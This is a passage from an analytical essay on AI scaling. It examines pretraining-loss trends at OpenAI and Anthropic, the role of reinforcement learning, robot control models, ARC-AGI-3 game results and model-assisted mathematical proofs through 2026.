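Tests of large models on physical scenes have mostly used pictures. In the study that Tenenbaum cites, published in January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took experiments that psychologists had run on people and gave them to models that accept images, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. In one experiment, the model judged whether a tower of blocks would stay up. In another, it judged how many blocks would fall if somebody removed a particular one. In others, it answered questions about the preferences of a character in a picture.

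The best models could count the blocks, but they did much worse at judging what would happen next or what would have happened if something had been different. None matched people across the tasks. Tenenbaum points out that psychologists originally designed these tasks to test simulation models like his own.

It's impossible to tell from a wrong answer about a tower whether the model got the physics wrong or misjudged the picture. For example, a tower might have three identical blocks, each 10 centimetres wide and placed 4 centimetres to the right of the one below. A single block stays up if its centre is above the block beneath it, so it can be shifted by up to 5 centimetres. The top block is therefore stable on the middle one, and the middle block would be stable on the bottom one if it had nothing on top of it. But the combined centre of mass of the top two blocks is 6 centimetres to the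 right of the bottom block's centre, which is past its edge, so the tower falls.

A model given these measurements in words could get the right answer with arithmetic explained in textbooks. From a picture, it would also have to detect a difference of a centimetre. A model that checked only whether each block sat safely on the one below would be right about many towers but wrong about this one, much like a taxi model that has learned the usual turns. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give the same model the same towers both as pictures and as measurements.

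Schulze Buschoff and a different group of colleagues, including Tenenbaum, later trained models on correct answers to such problems. The models got better at the kind of problem they were trained on, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to scenes that looked different or to other kinds of reasoning. Luo and colleagues' plan to teach core knowledge through simulated lessons could run into the same problem.

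The models in the January 2025 study are now old, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, still describes language models as prone to error with maps and physical scenes, according to 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. The article's main example, however, is the 2024 taxi experiment, whose small models had never trained on ordinary text. LeCun says that AMI's video models already detect physically impossible events on screen. If a language model missed the same event in a video but recognised it as impossible from a written description, it would have the physical knowledge and lack only a way to connect it to video.

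## How much of recent progress comes from predicting text

The taxi and planet experiments used small, purpose-built models. Until late 2026 there was little comparable evidence about the largest models, because companies kept their loss figures secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published how well their successive base models predict text. OpenAI's loss barely improved between 2023 and 2025, even though its models learned to reason through hard problems in that period, and then improved rapidly in 2026. Prediction is therefore still improving, but it can't account for all of the models' gains.

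### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has tracked the loss of its base models since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured this loss on a sample of internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki published the results in November 2026 to argue that AI companies should agree on limits based on such measurements. The log-perplexities in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

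| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

These figures are ordinary losses, calculated with natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as Raschka explains. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the true tokens, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

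Probabilities multiply over a long text, so a difference of 0.15 in the average, or an increase from 40 to 47 per cent, can have a large effect. For a typical piece of code 100 tokens long, the last model gives the exact text a probability about 3 million times as high as GPT-4 does. That doesn't make it 3 million times more useful, because a programmer seldom needs one exact piece of text.

All three losses are below 1.69, the limit that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for natural text. Code can have a lower loss because it is easier to predict than prose, since brackets have to close and names recur. The limit for OpenAI's code is unknown, so it is hard to say how much further the loss can fall. If the limit is 0.5, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37 per cent of the loss that training could still remove. If it is 0.7, the same step removed 71 per cent, and the improvement must soon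 slow down.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to guessing a coin toss at each token.

### The break in early 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, and two colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and a little under one at the new rate.

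Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining removable loss. If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should therefore fall by less each year. An acceleration means that compute grew unusually fast, that the data or methods improved, or that something is wrong with the measurement.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company could then apply all its delayed improvements together and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw considers this the explanation that any alternative must improve on, and criticises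 METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates is a good guide to the future. OpenAI took about three and a half years after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 to produce a model at 0.76, an average fall of roughly 0.04 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate, a little over a year and a half at that average, and more than three years at the old rate. The choice of trend therefore affects the forecast much more than the precision of the measurements does.

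The slope before the break averages over a period in which loss fell very unevenly. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only from about 0.91 to 0.90 over the next two years. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper line also covers models released over less than a year.

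There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the new one into 285. A model with an average loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 273. A model that predicts the file equally well using the new tokens has an average loss of 0.96, which looks worse by more than two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change of this kind could have hidden some real improvement during the flat period after GPT-4.

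The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Critics also object that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code could overstate how much they have improved at predicting other text. Ivanov tested models with public parameters on web text, code and a mixture of other data, and found that their scores on the three were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection, but Ivanov could not run the same check on OpenAI's models.

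### Anthropic's reply

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and it scores clearly higher on general capability than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

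Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the bend is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up. A cause that affected both companies equally, such as AI systems speeding up research everywhere, should have bent both curves about equally. But two noisy series from different data can't rule out a mixture of the two causes.

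Anthropic's models also needed less compute than many people assumed. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. That is under a tenth of the 10^27 operations projected from earlier growth for the year's largest runs. Better data and methods must therefore have contributed a good deal to these models' progress. This is compatible with the scaling view, but it weakens versions that attribute nearly all progress to computing power.

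### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Anthropic compares models using a capability index that combines many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

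Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 on both Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's similar one. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. If the two scales match, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Loss improved by only 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3. oaoage reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

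OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. If asked for 487 × 36, a model that answers immediately has to produce the first digit of 17,532 without having done the calculation. A model that reasons first can write that 487 × 30 is 14,610 and 487 × 6 is 2,922, then add them. Each step is much easier to predict than the answer alone. Both models might be equally good at predicting the next token in text written by others, and so have the same loss, but only the second has learned to use its predictions to work out an answer. OpenAI reports that this kind of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

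OpenAI made GPT-4.5 larger and it predicted text better, but unlike o1 and o3, it did not reason at length before answering. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. Better prediction clearly helped, though o1 and o3 gained more with almost no change in loss.

Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. This probably goes too far, because a company that learns to reach the same loss with a smaller model has improved its pretraining, and can use the compute it saves to let the model reason for longer. The published curve doesn't show this kind of improvement because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the compute used to train them.

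However, the timing supports Mowshowitz's broader point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how fast four measures of ability grew before and after reasoning models arrived in 2024. On three of them, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, which may explain the result, but there was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

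Epoch AI cautions that in those same months developers increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer. Reinforcement learning may therefore not account for all 22 of o3's extra points, since a model that has learned to reason also needs time to do so.

The commenter nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's had no similar speed-up until late 2025. Many people attribute the later speed-up to AI systems helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The data are sparse, but this explanation needs only one cause for both speed-ups.

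OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when their loss was flat. When their loss began falling quickly in 2026, the general indices of ability showed no matching change in trend. This is surprising if loss measures intelligence. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year should add more than 50 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year.

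Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use a long series of output tokens. The indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score better by improving at either. If OpenAI's gains shifted in 2026 from using output tokens to predicting text, loss could break its trend while the indices stayed on theirs. METR calls this a hypothesis and published it as a note, which receives less review than its reports.

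### Progress at a fixed level of prediction

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 involves only two models. Ivanov estimated the same effect using 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging in size from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured how well each one's base model predicted text written after its training data ended, adjusting for differences in tokenizers. Ivanov then used a simple formula to predict each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from the base model's log-perplexity on that text and the finished model's release date.

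The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. It predicts that if two models released a year apart have equal perplexity, the newer one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so an estimated 52 per cent of their improvement is not explained by lower perplexity (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent).

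The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, so we can't credit this half of the progress to reinforcement learning and the other half to text prediction. Developers had more compute for producing answers and better examples for later training, and may have chosen pretraining text that was more useful without being easier to predict. The open models came after the first jump in reasoning, so we can learn little about 2024 from the estimate. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the companies with the most advanced models.

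It may be unsound to divide the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A field's area is its length times its width, so we can ask how much area another metre of length would add, but no particular share of the existing area comes from length. Pretraining and reinforcement learning probably combine similarly. Better predictions give trial and error more successes to reinforce, and better reasoning makes more use of each prediction. The share credited to pretraining would then depend on where a developer starts, which may be why it looks tiny for OpenAI in 2024 and considerable for open models a year later.

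### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Reinforcement learning may only have improved reliability on tasks that GPT-4o could already do. Researchers have tested this on smaller models by comparing what a model can solve in one attempt with what it can solve in many.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in 1 per cent of them. With 256 attempts at each, it is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B. Reinforcement learning then raises its success on A to 95 per cent, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that occasionally worked on B.

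| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, average of A and B | 25.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and many benchmarks. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had 256 attempts. They concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models.

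This is to be expected, because the training method needs some successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns least from the problems that most need a new approach, because all its attempts at them fail. The paper argues that the model needs extra structure, such as a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, before rewards can take it beyond its original range.

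Giving a base model 256 attempts at each problem can also overstate what it knows. Answers to the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Unless someone also checks the reasoning, some of the base model's correct answers may be lucky guesses.

Later experiments found clearer gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming puzzles modelled on the game Manufactoria. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 other puzzles, it solved all 100. If the model could solve typical puzzles even once in 4,000 attempts before this training, it would probably have succeeded at least once in its first 12,800 attempts. The gain is therefore hard to describe as an existing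 ability becoming more reliable. But the starting model had already been trained on more than text prediction, and the puzzles were all of one kind.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked at mathematics problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model began to solve some of them, including some from a benchmark it had not trained on. The paper attributes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found to too much training on problems the model could already solve. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all of its first eight attempts, it solved more problems with 256 attempts than the base model did.

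The first of these results may partly reflect luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts with no further training. The base model may have been unlucky on some of the problems that look newly solvable, so the fair comparison is with a second round of its attempts. Luck is less likely to explain the gain from training on the hardest problems, because that gain was measured on the whole benchmark before and after training.

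Both sides could also be right about the same model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that a model's range first shrinks as training reinforces familiar solutions, but can expand if training continues. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before.

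The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 40 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will nearly always produce no solution. If reinforcement learning raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem 35 per cent of the time. This improvement can be described as making old skills more reliable or as creating a new ability, depending on whether success is measured on each step or on the whole problem.

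The origin of the steps matters for the scaling view. If people had already written down all ten in different places, the model learned the steps from text and learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. The scaling view allows for this kind of addition, even when nobody had found the combined solution before. It would be much harder to call the addition modest if the steps were new, as some of AlphaZero's strategies in Go were. The experiments on small models show that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it does without that training, but they seldom show whether the model found new steps or combined known ones.

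### The supply of text

Pretraining needs text as well as compute, and LeCun estimates that there are only 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10^26 operations needs a model with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A run ten times larger would need 58 trillion tokens, two to three times LeCun's estimate. Developers would therefore run out of public text at about the size of run they can now afford.

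Loss fell during 2026, so the limited supply of text has not stopped progress. Developers can postpone the limit, though not remove it, by training on the same text more than once, licensing private text, choosing better text or making the model larger than the standard recipe suggests. Raschka expects some further gains to come from unglamorous choices such as how much code to include.

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. Rewriting an encyclopedia article as questions and answers adds no facts, though it may make the facts easier to learn. But if a model writes a thousand programs and keeps the forty that pass their tests, the test results add information about which programs work, which was not in the original text. A later model trained to predict those forty programs is still predicting text, but it is learning from the results of trial and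 error.

Synthetic data makes it harder to work out how much of a model's improvement comes from pretraining and how much from later training. If a company uses its best reasoning model to write part of the next model's pretraining text, some of the benefit of reinforcement learning will show up as lower loss in the next base model and look like progress in prediction. Companies rarely publish what their training data contains, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from this.

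### Text alone, and text with additions

GPT-4.5 is the closest test in these records of scaling prediction by itself, but not a close one, because OpenAI also gave it some later training. Its results support the claim that more prediction brings more ability, but it scored below o1, whose base model was worse at predicting. The model at 0.76 is no better as a test of text alone, because OpenAI reports the loss of its base model, while the mathematical results presumably came from a finished system that had also learned by reinforcement to reason at length. There is no record of what the base model could have done without that training.

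The claim that a model built on text is enough has gained more support. The additions have worked, and so far they have built on text prediction rather than replaced it. The shortcut view predicts this too, since Karpathy describes pretraining as the stage that makes trial and error possible. Sutton can fairly point out that many of the largest gains came when models began to learn from whether their answers were right. But he also said that starting from human text had always gone badly in practice, and it has gone very well for code and mathematics.

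It is less clear how far this extends beyond code and mathematics. Reinforcement learning has helped most on tasks where a computer can check the result, so progress on other tasks probably depends more on pretraining. The faster fall in loss during 2026 could matter a great deal for those other tasks. But both companies' published curves show loss on their own code, and loss on medical notes or descriptions of a kitchen may not have fallen at the same rate.

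## Where abilities remain uneven: physical skill, learning speed and invention

Everyone in the dispute expected language models to have uneven abilities, but they disagreed about which weaknesses would last. LeCun expected models to keep failing where success depends on the physical effects of an action. Tenenbaum expected trouble in unfamiliar situations. Sutton thought models would not learn on the job or get far beyond what people already know. On the shortcut view, models should be worst at skills that nobody writes down. During 2026 models proved famous conjectures and learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, but robots have improved more slowly.

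### How a language model controls a robot

Many of the most general robot systems are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a language model that accepts images and train it to produce movements as well as words. In *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind did this by treating movements as text. The team divided each part of a movement, such as how far the robot's hand goes forward or how much it turns, into 256 steps and gave each step a token. For example, if the hand could move up to 10 centimetres forward or back, moving it 4 centimetres forward would be step 179. The model learned from recordings of people operating robots, with the same loss as for text. To act, it takes in a camera image and an instruction, produces one small movement, and repeats the process with a new image.

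The team compared versions of the model trained on the same robot recordings, with and without pretraining on images and text from the web. The table gives their average success with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Parameters | Training | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Robot recordings only | 9 |
| 5 billion | Web data, then robot recordings | 42 |
| 5 billion | Web data, then both together | 44 |
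| 55 billion | Web data, then robot recordings | 52 |
| 55 billion | Web data, then both together | 63 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because a network with 5 billion parameters is far too large for that amount of robot data. RT-1, a much smaller earlier system with no large language model, succeeded 32 per cent of the time, still only half as often as the best RT-2. On tasks that both systems had practised, each succeeded about nine times in ten, so pretraining helped mainly with things the robot had not met before.

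When someone asked RT-2 to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. It had learned from the web what a dinosaur is, but it had learned no new kinds of movement there. It could grip the toy only because the robot recordings it was trained on included similar grips. The shortcut view predicts this pattern.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, found something similar in 2025 with its model π0.5. When trained without web data, the model did ordinary housework about as well, but it was much worse at fetching objects it had never handled. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared robots built on different pretrained models. Pretraining helped consistently, but a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it would control a robot, and the models' main weakness was in their vision. This is some evidence against the scaling view, since it suggests that a more capable language model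 would not by itself make a much better robot. None of these experiments tested pretraining on text alone, because all the models had also learned from pictures.

### Unfamiliar homes and roads

Robots can now do simple jobs in places they have never been. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Etukuru and colleagues trained robots on five such jobs, including opening drawers and picking up paper bags, with about 1,000 demonstrations of each. In new places, the robots succeeded about 74 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o checked the result and had the robot try again after a failure, the success rate rose to 90 per cent. But housework consists of many such jobs in a row, so even occasional failures make it likely that at least one job will go wrong.

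π0.5 attempted longer jobs, such as tidying a bedroom or putting away dishes, in homes it had not seen. Its developers had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with a great deal of data from other robots and the web. They also trained versions on fewer homes. With all 100, the model did about as well in a new home as a version that had practised in that very home. It still made mistakes, but unfamiliar surroundings were evidently no longer the main cause. These results are from 2024 and 2025, and the best robots of late 2026 are probably more reliable.

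LeCun often says that no robot can match a house cat. A cat can jump onto a shelf it has never seen, squeeze past a vase and adjust when the shelf wobbles. Robots may fail at this because they lack some foundation that animals have, or only because they have had too little practice.

Good evidence suggests that data matters. Four-legged robots walk well because a simulator can give them almost unlimited practice on rough ground. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that a robot trained this way, without a language model, had completed a mountain hike in about the time recommended for people. Simulating a hand that folds a wet towel is much harder, so robots have to learn such skills mostly from recordings. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings. By comparison, the 20 trillion tokens of public text that LeCun cites would take nearly a billion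 hours to read at the speed Ng uses.

Yet 270,000 hours is 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old is far more adaptable than the robots. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child's hands have thousands of touch sensors and most robot recordings contain little or no information about touch. Even so, a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Children also start with something that lets them learn from less data, and it presumably evolved. Developers may be able to make up for its absence in robots with more data, as they did with language, but they can't copy robot data from the internet.

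Self-driving cars show that machines can perceive and move well when the task is narrow enough, but they have needed far more practice than a person does. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had covered about 127 million miles with no one at the wheel. The company calculates that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo achieved this mainly by learning from driving rather than from text. Its preparation included some 20 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation, whereas a learner who practises for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 1,500 miles. Driving is also a poor guide to how soon robots will be good with their hands, because it requires avoiding objects rather than handling them.

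### Learning language from what a child hears

The same problem arises with language. GPT-3 trained on thousands of times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, according to Ng's figures in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*. Since 2023, an annual competition called the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, including transcripts of speech to children.

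One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are lost" and "The keys to the cabinet is lost". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. On the competition's tests, the 2023 winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words, so a learner can acquire most of English grammar from far less text than the whole internet. However, the winning models went through their small body of text hundreds of times, which no child does. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes and added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a larger one.

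Results in the 2024 competition depended strongly on how much compute each team used, even though the amount of text was fixed. The best entry was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in missing words. Teams could also train on pictures with captions, but none of the entries that did so beat the organisers' baseline models. This is some evidence against the idea that children learn language so efficiently because they see the world, but captioned photographs are a poor substitute for watching someone point at a dog and say "dog".

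These small models can't explain a tax form or prove a theorem. Larger models seem to need the extra hundreds of billions of words more for knowledge and reasoning than for grammar. Critics who compare models with children therefore have a weaker case about language itself, but they are still right about sample efficiency more broadly.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The amount of text a model was trained on is a poor guide to how quickly it learns something new afterwards. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence consists of this later learning. A system can be very skilled because its developers gave it a lot of practice, so he looks at how efficiently it acquires skills it was not prepared for.

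His latest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and must find out by trying things what the shapes are, what the actions do and how to win. On each level, the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed when they first played. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

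The best model scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8 per cent, although it had already proved a mathematical conjecture open since the 1970s. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software and 99.9 per cent with a version adapted to OpenAI's models. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for December.

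| Model | Standard software (per cent) | Adapted software (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The software around a model, often called a harness, makes such a difference because it controls what the model remembers. The standard version keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted version also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When the software kept Sol's reasoning, Sol finished all six levels with no change to the model itself.

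*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the software around the model, but the same software can't make every model play well. intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes an estimate published with Astra's results that Sol would have scored about 30 per cent with OpenAI's version of the software. On that estimate, the model accounts for the other 70 points of Astra's score. More elaborate software can contribute more. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from about 30 to 100 per cent by placing it in a larger agent system. That result is less convincing than Astra's because developers can study the public games in advance, whereas Astra was tested on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

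Standard software treats all companies alike, and it measures whether a model knows what is worth writing down. But the adapted version seems fairer for judging how fast a system learns, because no one would measure an animal's learning by erasing its memory between attempts.

### What the games say about the rival positions

In late 2025, Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He expected a leading model to master the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in about a year, but Astra did so in six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI sooner. He could still argue that he was right about pretraining, since the successful systems work out a game's rules while playing rather than recalling memorised ones.

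A supporter of scaling can reply that a pretrained language model does the working out. Chollet also made his remark after OpenAI's loss had hardly fallen for two years. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, scores on his test rose too. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its play. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that further pretraining had stopped helping.

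The way Astra plays gives some support to Tenenbaum's position. Astra represents each game as a set of logical rules and invents a shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of several moving parts. With Zeng and colleagues' software, a model goes further and writes the rules as a program. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and then uses it to plan. This is close to what Tenenbaum proposes, a world model in the form of a program that predicts the results of actions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it vindication for those who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world.

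However, nobody had to build such a model into Astra by hand. Tenenbaum doubted that world models would emerge from learning patterns in data, but Astra builds usable ones for games it has never seen. Marcus points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is. The games also suit a system of this sort, because a coloured square is either there or not and the same action always follows the same rules. Physical objects such as a wet towel are harder to describe in logical shorthand.

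Some of this may not require training on text. Chollet's two earlier tests consist of static puzzles, like those that Liao and Gu's system tackled by compression alone. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer trained only on about a thousand such puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the first test's public puzzles but only 7 per cent on the second test. Faisal reports that a larger network, with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36 per cent on the second test, while the winning entry scored 91 per cent. Small networks can therefore learn a good deal of abstract reasoning from very little data, but systems that start with a language model are still well ahead.

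ARC Prize also defines efficiency in these games narrowly, counting a system's actions but not the money spent running it or the text it was trained on. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable on the shortcut view, because human players' scores leave out evolution too. Someone interested in what it takes to create a fast learner would want to include pretraining.

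### Learning after deployment

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open language model that scored 76 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The agent tries out short series of actions and saves what it learns in files, including confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It never changes its parameters in response to the test games, so in that sense Sutton's prediction that text-based systems would not learn on the job still holds.

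虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) observes that Astra discards the shorthand it invents after using it, so nothing builds up from one task to the next. A person who had played a hundred of these games would be better at the next one.

Saved files can make up for some of this. An assistant that records a client's preferred wording can look it up next month. Faisal reports that the best paper prize in the 2026 competition went to a paper with a similar idea, in which a model keeps a complete history of what it saw and did and searches it with code. The history can be far longer than the model could read at once. This is useful because someone who takes in 20,000 words a day at work takes in 5 million in a year, several times what fits in a prompt of a million tokens.

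But a diary only helps with things its owner can put into words and knows to look up. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. If that sense comes from thousands of small corrections, written rules won't fully replace it. Developers can add such experience to the parameters when they train the next model, but every user gets the same update, months later. Sutton's objection therefore holds for the models themselves, but its practical importance depends on how much of a job can be written down.

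### Proofs and calculations

Language models have contributed new results in mathematics rather than becoming the echo chamber that Silver and Sutton warned of. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the best-known open problem in the subject. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate. Faisal also mentions a proof by OpenAI about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in a version that includes an outside force.

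GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. In terms of roads, the conjecture is that if closing any one road in a network never cuts one place off from another, there is a set of round trips that together use every road exactly twice. Mathematicians had looked for a proof since the 1970s without finding one, so Sol could not have copied it from its training text.

Success is still uneven within mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems with known answers. On a test of 68 unsolved problems, Astra solved two. Repeated attempts brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Even so, Astra settled two open questions for a few hundred dollars of computing each, which would have been remarkable a year earlier.

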